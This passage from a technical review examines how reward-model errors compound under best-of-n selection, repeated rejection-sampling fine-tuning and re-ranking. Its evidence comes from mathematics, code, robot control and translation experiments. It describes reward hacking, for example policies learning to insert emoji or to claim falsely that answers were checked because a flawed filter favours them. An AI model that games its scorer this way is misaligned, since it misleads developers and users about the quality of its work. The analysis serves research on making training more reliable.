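|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results are strong evidence for logarithmic growth of some kind, but barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for this size of reward model. Returns diminish quickly in either case. When $M$ grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%.

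Two features of the experiment limit its use as a guide to choosing $n$. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the number of candidates at which it occurs, so they test the recommended $K$ only indirectly. The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

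### When a rise and fall must occur

According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, for any bounded true reward, the best-of-n curve either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

This is too broad. Suppose that true reward is 1 for responses between the 20th and 40th percentiles of score and between the 90th and 95th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

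$$0.4^n - 0.2^n + 0.95^n - 0.9^n.$$

This equals 0.25 at $n = 1$, 0.18 at 4, 0.26 at 13 and 0.07 at 50, so the curve falls, rises and falls again. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$.

The conclusion does hold if average true reward, plotted against the score, turns at most once. In that case, a rise followed by a fall must occur under two conditions:

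- Two candidates give a higher average true reward than one.
- At the very top of the score range, responses with higher scores have lower true rewards.

The paper replaces the first condition with a weaker one, that true reward rises with the score at the bottom of the range. This weaker condition doesn't guarantee that a second candidate raises the average true reward. If true reward climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of scores and then falls steadily back to 0, the average is 0.50 with one candidate and 0.37 when the higher-scoring of two is chosen.

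Reward hacking is inevitable only when conditions like these hold, though the researchers simply call it inevitable. A reward model whose highest scores are reliable wouldn't meet the second condition. In an experiment with small reward models trained on labels from a larger one, the researchers saw the rise and fall in some training runs.

### Harm in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how selection errors can affect a robot's actions. The study used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, to generate between 1 and 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence. The simulated robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress, and then the process was repeated.

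The researchers added one of three errors to the simulator used for prediction: it misplaced objects at random, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, made the robot's arm respond too weakly, or made it respond too strongly. The environment in which the robot acted stayed accurate. They tested 60 cases and counted an episode as safely completed if the robot finished its task without violating any safety constraint.

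| Tasks and scoring error | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, no error | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, three errors combined | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda can, misplaced objects | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
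| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Across all cases, selection with a flawed simulator still helped slightly. It gave about half the improvement in safe completion that an accurate simulator did, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations. The last three rows are much worse, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results, and the soda and banana figures come from only ten episodes each. The decline near people is better supported, because safe completion still fell from 77% to 64% with 18 repetitions per task instead of 10.

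Not every decline fits the usual definition of over-optimisation, in which the predicted score rises while the true score falls. In the tasks near people, the predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates. Placing a frying pan is a clearer example of over-optimisation. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their accurately simulated score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with misplaced objects, but always did with accurate scoring and enough candidates.

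To see how unsafe actions got through, Khattar and colleagues re-examined decisions from episodes with misplaced objects. They considered only actions the simulator predicted were safe and picked the one with the most predicted progress. This rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions that they left out at 5 candidates because no action looked safe. But unsafe choices also rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 16 to 42 when it was too responsive.

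The researchers planted these errors in a simulator rather than producing them by training on the wrong data, so the study is evidence about selection alone. The task also differs from answering a question once, because an episode can involve up to 40 decisions and a single bad one can violate a safety constraint.

### When more candidates do no harm

The benefit of more candidates is clearest with an exact checker. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, extra candidates can only improve the chance of finding a right one. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) notes that a proof checker can certify a formal statement, while unit tests verify only the behaviour they test and a reward model only makes a prediction.

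The chance that at least one candidate is correct can keep rising as the number of candidates grows. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), at least one of 100 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct on 82.9% of problems from the MATH dataset, and at least one of 10,000 was correct on 98.44%. An exact checker would have found a correct solution whenever there was one, but selection by majority voting or reward models stopped improving after about 100 candidates.

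An imperfect checker that only accepts or rejects also avoids the decline. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that returns a random accepted candidate, or nothing if the checker rejects them all. Let $a$ be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of returning a correct answer is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right).$$

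This never falls as $n$ grows, but it can't exceed $a/s$, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Suppose that 10% of candidates are correct and the checker accepts 90% of these. The table shows the effect of accepting even a few wrong ones:

| Candidates | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | Checker accepts no wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 16 | 60% | 78% |
| 64 | 67% | 99.8% |

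Choosing at random among accepted answers doesn't favour the ones that fool the checker most, whereas choosing the highest score does.

More attempts can still be harmful if a wrong answer is worse than none. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming tasks until a solution passed the ordinary tests, then ran more thorough tests. Tasks that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and the programs that eventually passed were more often wrong. After subtracting a penalty for wrong programs, the researchers found that the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing cost nothing.

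Checking the final answer is also an inexact test of a solution. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), automatic checks gave higher accuracy than manual review at every number of candidates, because some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. An accuracy curve that rises under automatic checks may therefore overstate how many solutions are sound.

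Strong reward models can delay or avoid a decline, but their strength depends on the task. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak judges and reward models, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from 4 to 64 candidates gave 86–93% accuracy on the MATH-500 problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from choosing among answers that a single AI judge accepted.

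Other curves level off because the policy is already good, so a plateau is not evidence that the reward model has begun to fail. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), every selection method stopped improving at a small number of candidates when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions. With a weaker policy, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accuracy kept rising because small sets of candidates often contained no correct solution.

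Finally, many experiments use too few candidates to reveal a flaw that appears only at the highest scores. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 candidates in most of their tests, and their verifier still improved accuracy at that number but failed with more.

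## How filtering passes scoring errors into training data

A policy fine-tuned on filtered data learns from every response the filter kept, so the make-up of the whole set matters, including which prompts it covers.

### Comparing scores across prompts

A filter that applies one threshold to all responses has to compare scores across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does not make comparable. Take a trained reward model $r$ and add a different constant $b(x)$ to the scores for each prompt $x$:

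$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x).$$

Adding a constant $b(x)$ for each prompt $x$ to a reward model $r$ gives a model $r'$ that fits any set of preference pairs equally well, because the constant cancels within each pair. Keeping the top response per prompt selects the same text under both models. Filtering with a fixed threshold $\tau$ can select different text, because $r' > \tau$ means $r > \tau - b(x)$, so the threshold on $r$ varies by prompt.

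Suppose a policy answers prompts A and B equally well, but the reward model adds 1 to every score for B. Without this error, the scores for each prompt would be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1 keeps 16% of the responses to A and 50% of those to B, so about three-quarters of the kept responses are to B. These are also worse on average, at 0.8 standard deviations above the mean compared with 1.5 for A.

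Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) call comparisons across prompts "meaningless" in *RAFT* and mainly rank responses within each prompt. They note that a global ranking makes better use of samples because it needs only one response per prompt. "Meaningless" may be too strong, since the loss allows arbitrary offsets between prompts but doesn't cause them. The offsets also aren't arbitrary in an outcome reward model trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, because adding a constant to its scores would change the probability it gives each label.

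*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) tried both a global threshold and a separate threshold for each source sentence in machine translation, and got generally similar results. The test used only one dataset, and translation quality is probably easier to compare across prompts than the quality of open-ended answers.

Even when scores are comparable across prompts, a threshold tends to drop hard prompts because few of their responses are good. Keeping the top response per prompt instead retains every prompt, including those with no correct response. If each response has a 30% chance of being correct and the policy samples four per prompt, about 24% of prompts will have no correct response, and a wrong answer will enter the data for each of them however well the reward model ranks responses.

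### How many wrong responses get through

Suppose 30% of a policy's samples are correct, and a filter passes 80% of the correct samples and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it keeps 240 correct and 70 wrong, so 77% of the kept data is correct. If distribution shift causes the reward model to overrate more wrong samples, and the filter now passes 30% of all wrong samples, it keeps 240 correct and 210 wrong, and the correct share falls to 53%.

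A developer could easily mistake this change for progress, because the number of samples that pass rises from 310 to 450, as it would if the policy had improved.

In general, if a share $p$ of samples is correct and the filter passes a share $a$ of correct samples and $b$ of wrong ones, then

$$\frac{\text{correct samples kept}}{\text{wrong samples kept}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{b}.$$

The shift in the example cuts $a/b$ from 8 to 2.7. The same filter gives very different results on hard and easy prompts:

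| Correct before filtering | Correct after, if 10% of wrong samples pass | Correct after, if 30% of wrong samples pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 12% |
| 30% | 77% | 53% |
| 80% | 97% | 91% |

Most of the data kept on hard prompts is wrong even before the shift, while on easy prompts the filter can improve little. *Q-NL Verifier* (2025) used a learned model to score pairs of a database query and a natural-language question, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.6. Hand-checked accuracy rose on every dataset, with larger gains where the initial quality was worse. The filter usually kept more than half of the pairs.

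### Scattered and systematic errors

Two filters can keep the same share of wrong responses and still do different amounts of harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if, among responses that are equally correct, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the response. A policy therefore can't learn which responses will benefit from a random error. A systematic error occurs when a response has a particular feature, such as a certain word or layout, so a policy can learn to produce that feature.

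Fine-tuning makes the policy more likely to produce each response that passes the filter. Wrong answers that pass by chance tend to contain different mistakes, so their effects on the policy partly cancel, though the policy may still memorise individual mistakes. Correct answers have more in common and reinforce one another. If the wrong answers that pass share a feature, training on each of them makes the policy more likely to reproduce that feature.

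Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 samples are wrong answers that falsely claim to have been checked, and that no other samples make this claim. If the filter passes 10% of all wrong answers at random, about 5 of the 310 kept responses (1.6%) contain the claim. If it instead passes all 50, along with 20 of the other 650 wrong answers, 16% of the kept responses contain the claim, compared with 5% of the original samples. In both cases, 77% of the kept responses are correct.

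Dong and colleagues saw both kinds of error while fine-tuning a language model on its own highest-scoring responses. When they added random noise to the scores, training went almost as well as without it. Noise that shifted all the scores for a prompt together also did little harm, as expected from a method that ranks responses within each prompt. But an early version of their reward model mistakenly favoured responses containing emoji and the symbol #, and the policy soon began inserting them at random positions in its text. They noticed because the filtered data had become less diverse, and fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected samples before training.

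Random and systematic errors also have different effects in reinforcement learning. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the rates at which the checker accepts wrong responses and rejects correct ones. With the error rates in the example, this factor would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, so learning would be slower but still in the right direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors can delay training, make it level off or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. To judge a filter, developers therefore need to know what the wrongly accepted responses have in common as well as the total error rate.

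Systematic rejections also affect what the policy learns. If a filter always rejects correct answers that express uncertainty, as some of the reward models Fein and colleagues tested might, the policy will learn to sound certain.

### Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning

RAFT, short for "reward ranked fine-tuning", repeats the filtering many times. In each round, Dong and colleagues took 2,048 prompts, sampled up to 32 responses to each, kept the highest-scoring one and fine-tuned the policy on the results. The new policy then wrote the responses for the next round. The average score on new prompts rose from 0.77 for the starting model, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, to 2.29. The responses that people had preferred in the original dataset averaged 1.87.

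In principle, selection compounds very quickly. If a share $F$ of the policy's responses to a prompt score no higher than some value, the best of $n$ does so with probability $F^n$. If fine-tuning copied the winners' distribution exactly, the next round would turn $F^n$ into $(F^n)^n = F^{n^2}$, and after $t$ rounds the result would be

$$F^{\,n^t}.$$

Three rounds of best-of-8 would amount to best-of-512 from the original policy, so a flaw too rare to matter when $n = 8$ could become common within a few rounds.

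Real fine-tuning copies the highest-scoring responses much less accurately. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with eight samples per prompt, the best responses from the starting policy had an average score of 2.48. After training, which typically took 15 to 18 rounds, the final policy averaged only 2.14 at the same sampling temperature. All those rounds raised the average score by less than one round of perfect copying would have. This is only partly reassuring, because a policy may learn a simple feature such as emoji use much faster than it learns to write better answers.

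A threshold filter can also go wrong over several rounds of filtering and training. The next table continues the example of false claims, assuming that each new policy exactly reproduces the mix of responses in the kept data and that the filter's pass rates stay fixed. The last column shows the results if the filter instead passes a random 10% of all wrong answers.

| Rounds | Correct | False claims of checking | Samples that pass | Correct, with random errors |
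|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | 77% | 16% | 78% | 77% |
| 2 | 79% | 21% | 84% | 96% |
| 5 | 66% | 34% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 39% | 61% | 92% | nearly 100% |

With systematic errors, accuracy peaks after two rounds and then falls, while the pass rate keeps rising. This over-optimisation happens because each round favours whichever group passes most often, and the filter passes every false claim but only 80% of correct answers. With random errors, correct answers pass most often, so repeated filtering removes the mistakes.

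Dong and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall with real models. They trained policies using two small reward models and measured true reward with a larger one, which is itself only a substitute for human judgement. True reward first rose, then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising or levelled off. The fall was much larger with the weaker small model, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. True reward typically dropped once the small model's score rose more slowly or stopped rising, so they recommend stopping early.

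ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues tested on translation, separates sampling from selection. In a "Grow" step, the policy generates many translations of each sentence. Several "Improve" steps then filter this same set with a rising reward threshold, for example 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9, and fine-tune the policy on the translations that pass. Raising the threshold increases selection shift, while another Grow step adds generator shift because the new samples come from a changed policy.

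On German-to-English translation, the average score rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after two Grow steps with three Improve steps each. Human raters also preferred the ReST translations to the original policy's, but they gave the best ratings after a single Grow step, even though the average score kept rising with more Grow steps. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward model generalised worse as the policy moved away from the policy that wrote the earlier samples. They suggest updating the reward model with human labels between Grow steps, much as Meta updated its reward models for Llama 2.

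*Beyond Human Data* (2023) uses a simplified version of ReST with a yes-or-no reward for mathematics and code. An answer that passes cannot score any higher, but the policy can still learn any flaw that the checker reliably accepts.

Repeated filtering can also damage abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, repeatedly fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on its best-of-n responses to chat prompts. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. These declines are forgetting rather than scoring errors, but a developer who tracked only the reward would miss both kinds of problem.

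### Where in the score range rewards are reliable

A filter may work better if it avoids samples whose scores are weak indicators of quality. To identify such scores, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, sampled ten programs for each of 164 coding problems. They grouped programs with similar scores, measured the share of correct programs in each group, and repeated the process ten times. That share was consistent across repetitions for high and low scores but varied more for middling ones. The same pattern appeared on two other coding datasets and two mathematics datasets.

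Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfectly calibrated reward model. If 100 programs each have a 50% chance of being correct, the measured share of correct programs would typically vary by about 5 points between repetitions. With a 95% chance, it would vary by only about 2 points. Middling scores may therefore be accurate on average but are of little use for predicting whether a particular program works.

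Among the errors at the extremes, a wrong program with a high score mixed up two correct approaches to converting fractions to decimals, and so put a bracket in the wrong place. A correct program with a low score packed several operations into one line. If a filter regularly made such errors, a policy trained on the filtered data would learn to write readable code, whether or not the code worked.

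Zhang, Shen and colleagues then tried several ways of filtering responses during reinforcement learning. They compared how well scores predicted correctness among the kept responses, using $R^2$, the share of variation explained, and how many problems from LeetCode programming contests the trained policy solved:

| Responses used for training | $R^2$ before training | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|
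| All | 0.886 | 29.8% |
| Highest-scoring only | 0.454 | 16.8% |
| Highest-scoring half the time, otherwise a random other response | 0.922 | 33.0% |
| Highest-scoring or lowest-scoring, equally often | 0.952 | 30.4% |

The $R^2$ in the second row could be low even if the top scores are accurate, because the kept responses all have high scores and little variation remains for the scores to explain. The researchers attribute the poor result after training to the lack of bad examples, which reinforcement learning needs for contrast.

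Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't need bad examples in the same way. With RAFT, which keeps only the top response to each prompt, the share of LeetCode problems solved rose from 15.2% to 17.8%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against this kind of filtering for fine-tuning. It is also too small to show much about rare flaws, because a set of 1,640 programs would contain only one or two responses of a kind that occurs once in 1,000.

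### Choosing a threshold

A strict threshold keeps fewer wrong responses but also leaves less data. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, combine the two considerations in a "balance score". If a filter keeps $n_i$ responses to a prompt, of which $n_i'$ are unique and correct, the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{n_i'}{n^*},\, 1\right) \cdot \frac{n_i'}{n_i},$$

where $n^*$ is roughly the number of correct responses wanted per prompt. With $n^* = 8$, keeping only two responses, both correct, scores 0.25. Keeping 64 responses, of which 16 are correct, also scores 0.25. Keeping 12, of which 9 are correct, scores 0.75.

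Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on its own solutions to mathematics problems. Their reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, plus the lowest score that a process reward model (PRM) gave to any step. Before each round, they chose the reward threshold and sampling temperature that gave the highest balance score on 600 training problems. A higher temperature makes the solutions more varied.

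The best threshold was strictest at the start, which makes sense because a better policy needs less filtering. If the share of correct samples rises from 30% to 60%, a loose filter that passes 90% of correct samples and 25% of wrong ones produces data that is 84% correct. The strict filter in the earlier example produced data that was 77% correct and kept half as many samples. However, as the policy improves, it moves away from the reward model's training data, so a filter may pass more wrong samples than it did at first.

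In practice, the threshold hardly changed. It was 0 in the first round and −0.1 in every later round. Adjusting only the threshold raised accuracy on the MATH dataset from 23.2% to 24.6%, adjusting only the temperature raised it to 25.0%, and adjusting both raised it to 27.8%. These results support tuning the two settings together more than any particular threshold schedule.

The same study gives some evidence that a learned filter can help even when developers know the right answers. Across three simpler training methods, adding the PRM to the answer check raised accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) by 2.8 to 5.8 points. On the harder MATH problems, the gain was only 0.2 to 1.4 points.

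Theory also suggests that no single threshold suits every case. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) shows how, in linear regression, the threshold affects the error in accepted data and the number and variety of accepted samples. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies repeated retraining with biased verifiers and finds that the benefit depends on the sample size and the verifier's bias and selectivity.

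### Experiments with imperfect filters

Much of the recent evidence comes from programming, where tests written by a language model often replace a reward model. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions that passed or failed such tests. One comparison used two datasets with the same problems, so differences in problem selection could not affect the result. Solutions passed 85% of their tests on average in one dataset and 5% in the other. The model trained on the higher-scoring solutions did 3 points better across six benchmarks, so even a flawed filter can help.

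With the number of training examples held constant, requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring more than two made it worse. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. In a separate experiment, training on a harder mix of problems gave a 6-point advantage over an easier mix, so the loss of hard problems could outweigh the gain from more accurate solutions.

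Accepting solutions that passed only 60% to 80% of the tests usually worked better than requiring 100%, but this depended on the quality of the tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% reduced the score by half a point with simple tests but raised it by a point with more thorough ones.

Requiring a perfect pass rate was too strict, probably because it rejected many sound solutions. In a manual check, 49% of the solutions that the simple tests had rejected passed tests written by junior programming experts. The experts judged only 21% of the model-written tests to be both correct and complete, so some accepted solutions probably contained mistakes that the tests didn't catch.

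Gureja and colleagues also asked two language models to choose a correct solution for each problem without running any code. This filtering worked about as well as filtering with the more thorough tests, even though each model's choices overlapped with the tests' selections by only about a third. Datasets of similar overall value can therefore contain quite different solutions, and perhaps different errors.

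*Terminal-Universe* (2026) tested filtering on records of a stronger model carrying out tasks at a computer's command line. The researchers trained one model on all the records and another on only those that passed a check:

| Type of task | Records used: all / passed | Score: all / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 35,100 / 25,400 | 56.0 / 56.4 |
| Harder | 7,100 / 3,500 | 53.2 / 55.4 |

Filtering removed half the data, yet it made almost no difference on the simpler tasks and seemed to help on the harder ones. But the gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance, since the reported uncertainties are between 2.1 and 3.3 points. The clearer benefit is that training on half the data did not worsen results.

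The most detailed audit concerns reinforcement learning, where the filter's pass/fail result is the reward. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems with hidden tests. They counted an error only if running code confirmed it. Of the distinct solutions that passed on tasks they had already cleaned up, 26.1% were wrong and another 37.3% were unclear. At most about 74% were therefore correct, close to the 77% in the worked example.

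The tests also rejected correct solutions. Among tasks that the starting model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that would reject some correct solutions, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A developer who dropped every prompt with a zero pass rate might therefore mistake many badly tested prompts for hard ones. Replacing the unsolved tasks with ones that the model sometimes solved gave no clear benefit, because the unsolved tasks had contributed almost nothing to training. Training on audited tasks instead improved results by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks.

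Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrongly accepted solutions made no detectable difference to the trained model. This is weak evidence that such solutions are harmless, because catching a quarter of them would lower their share of passing solutions only from 26% to about 21%, and the new tests might have missed the mistakes the policy was most likely to learn.

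## Using one reward model at several stages

A developer who has a reward model for filtering training data can also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning and to re-rank the finished model's answers. Each stage favours the same kinds of responses that the reward model overrates, so an error that is rare after one stage can become common after two.

### How two rounds of selection multiply

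Re-ranking after fine-tuning compounds in the same way as repeated filtering. If a share $F$ of the original policy's responses score no higher than some value, the share is $F^m$ for a policy that exactly reproduces best-of-$m$ outputs. Re-ranking $n$ responses from that policy with the same scores then gives

$$(F^m)^n = F^{mn}.$$

This is best-of-$mn$ from the original policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this fact. It repeatedly trains a policy to imitate the better of two samples, and eight perfect rounds would amount to best-of-256. If the scores are reliable, the developer gets the benefit of 256 candidates without sampling 256 responses to every question.

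If the scores are flawed, the flaws multiply too. The table returns to the reward model that scores nearly everything correctly but gives its top score to one worthless response in 1,000:

| Policy and re-ranking | Equivalent to | Chance that a worthless response wins | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, 16 candidates | Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned on best-of-16, no re-ranking | Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
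| Fine-tuned on best-of-16, 2 candidates | Best-of-32 | 3.2% | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned on best-of-16, 16 candidates | Best-of-256 | 23% | 0.77 |

A developer who tested the two stages separately would see a failure rate of 1.6% for each and might expect about 3% from the combination. The best number of candidates also falls, from about 31 for the original policy to 2 for the fine-tuned one, so a developer who tuned $n$ before fine-tuning should tune it again afterwards.

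### Imperfect imitation and different errors

As in repeated filtering, the effective n is smaller than the product of the two stages' n when the policy imitates the selected outputs imperfectly. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model to imitate best-of-8, ordinary fine-tuning on the selected summaries raised its scores noticeably less than methods that also used reinforcement learning. If training on best-of-16 outputs only raises a policy to the level of best-of-4, re-ranking 16 of its responses amounts to best-of-64, and the worthless response is selected 6.2% of the time.

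A flaw that is easy to learn, such as overusing emoji, may become more common than it would be under exact imitation. If fine-tuning made the worthless response 5% of the policy's output, re-ranking 16 candidates would return it 56% of the time, compared with 23% after exact imitation.

Re-ranking with a second reward model can help a lot if its errors differ from the first model's. Suppose the second model correctly gives a score of 0 to the worthless responses that the first model overrates, but overrates a different 1 in 1,000 responses, also worthless. The first model scores those correctly, so training on its highest-scoring responses almost eliminates them. Re-ranking 16 candidates with the second model then rarely returns a worthless response of either kind, and the average true reward is above 0.99. If the second model shares half of the first model's errors, re-ranking returns a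 worthless response about 12% of the time.

A second reward model makes much less difference when the errors are harmless noise. If each score is the true reward plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation as the true reward, two rounds of best-of-16 with one reward model raise the average true reward by about 2.0 standard deviations. Two reward models with unrelated errors raise it by about 2.1.

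### Re-ranking after reinforcement learning

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used human judges to test a combination of training and re-ranking. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser, then used a reward model both to re-rank answers and to train the model further with reinforcement learning. The judges preferred the answer ranked highest by the reward model out of 64 to a single answer from the fine-tuned model 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning to one from the fine-tuned model 58% of the time.

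Combining reinforcement learning with re-ranking was hardly better than re-ranking alone, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the systems they evaluated in full. They suggest two reasons. Both methods optimise the same reward model, which reinforcement learning in particular can easily over-optimise, and reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from when re-ranking. Generator shift may also have contributed, because the reward model was trained mainly on answers from the demonstration-trained policy, with and without re-ranking. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

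Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, provide evidence for the loss of variety. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. On programming-contest problems, the share solved in a single attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while the share solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. A second benchmark showed the same pattern. The training used no learned reward model whose errors could be exploited, so some correct solutions must have become too rare for 128 samples to find. The decline is small, though, and re-ranking with far fewer candidates would still have benefited from the training.

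Bagirov and colleagues propose training the policy for best-of-$k$ directly. Their method samples more than $k$ responses, forms every possible group of $k$ from them, and credits each response with the highest reward in each group it belongs to. This improved the expected best result by up to 3.7 points over other training methods. The method is probably riskier with a learned reward model, because the policy could earn a high reward by occasionally producing a badly overrated response.

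### Translation metrics as reward models

Machine translation provides the most detailed evidence on reuse, because researchers there have long trained models to predict human ratings of translations. These learned metrics can serve as reward models. Reference-based metrics such as COMET and BLEURT compare a translation with a human reference, while quality-estimation metrics such as COMET-QE need only the source text and the translation. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or strings of characters that a translation shares with the reference.

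Filtering with a learned metric can work well on its own. In *There's no Data Like Better Data*, Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) scored tens of millions of existing sentence pairs, kept the better half and trained new translation models on it. On one English-to-German test, the best filter, which was based on BLEURT, led to a COMET score of 83.5, compared with 81.8 for all the data and 80.8 for a random half. They chose COMET for their main comparisons because this filter was based on BLEURT. COMET might have favoured their other filter, CometKiwi, which is from the same family, but the BLEURT-based filter did slightly better, so evaluation bias is less likely to explain the gain.

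Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, used COMET-QE at three stages. For English to German, they kept the 500,000 best of 4.5 million sentence pairs and fine-tuned a T5 language model on them. They then trained this model by reinforcement learning, re-ranked 100 candidate translations of each sentence, or did both:

| Use of COMET-QE | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
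|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 35.0 |
| Filtering | 42.0 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.5 |
| Filtering and reinforcement learning | 44.7 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 36.0 |
| Filtering and re-ranking | 53.8 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| All three | 53.2 | 87.3 | 76.3 | 32.7 |

Filtering raised all four scores. Adding re-ranking raised COMET-QE by another 11.8 points, but BLEURT stayed the same and BLEU fell by 4 points. On a similar English-to-French test, re-ranking also lowered BLEURT, from 68.1 to 66.2.

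On all four datasets that Ramos and colleagues tested, combining reinforcement learning with re-ranking gave a slightly lower COMET-QE score than re-ranking alone, but a higher BLEU score. In theory, the effects of the two multiply, so the COMET-QE score should have been higher. Reinforcement learning may have made the candidates less varied, leaving fewer extreme translations for re-ranking to pick. In any case, it moved the policy much less than re-ranking did, raising COMET-QE by only 2.7 points.

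Ramos and colleagues had no human ratings of these translations, so it is hard to tell whether re-ranking improved them. BLEU can penalise a good translation for using different words from the human reference, so its fall doesn't prove that quality declined. The rise in COMET-QE is also weak evidence of improvement, since the researchers had picked translations that scored highly on it.

### Filtering compared with metric-guided decoding

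*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem it calls metric interference, in which developers evaluate a system with the same metric that influenced its outputs, or with a related one. The paper compares how much filtering and decoding each contribute to this interference.

For filtering, they trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples at random or took the ones that a quality-estimation metric scored highest. The table shows results for English to Chinese. MetricX predicts the severity of errors, so lower is better:

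| Filter | chrF | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.4 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.6 | 62.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.1 | 59.1 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.0 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Each filter scored highest on its own metric, so it is unclear which of the three is best. But nearly all the scores improved over random selection, including on metrics unrelated to the filter, so at least part of the gain is probably real.

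For decoding, Pombal and colleagues used a stronger translation model, Tower-v2-7B, and sampled 20 candidates for each text. They scored each candidate by treating the other candidates as reference translations and averaging the results, then returned the highest-scoring one. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding, a relative of best-of-n for reference-based metrics. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step, served as the baseline:

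| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
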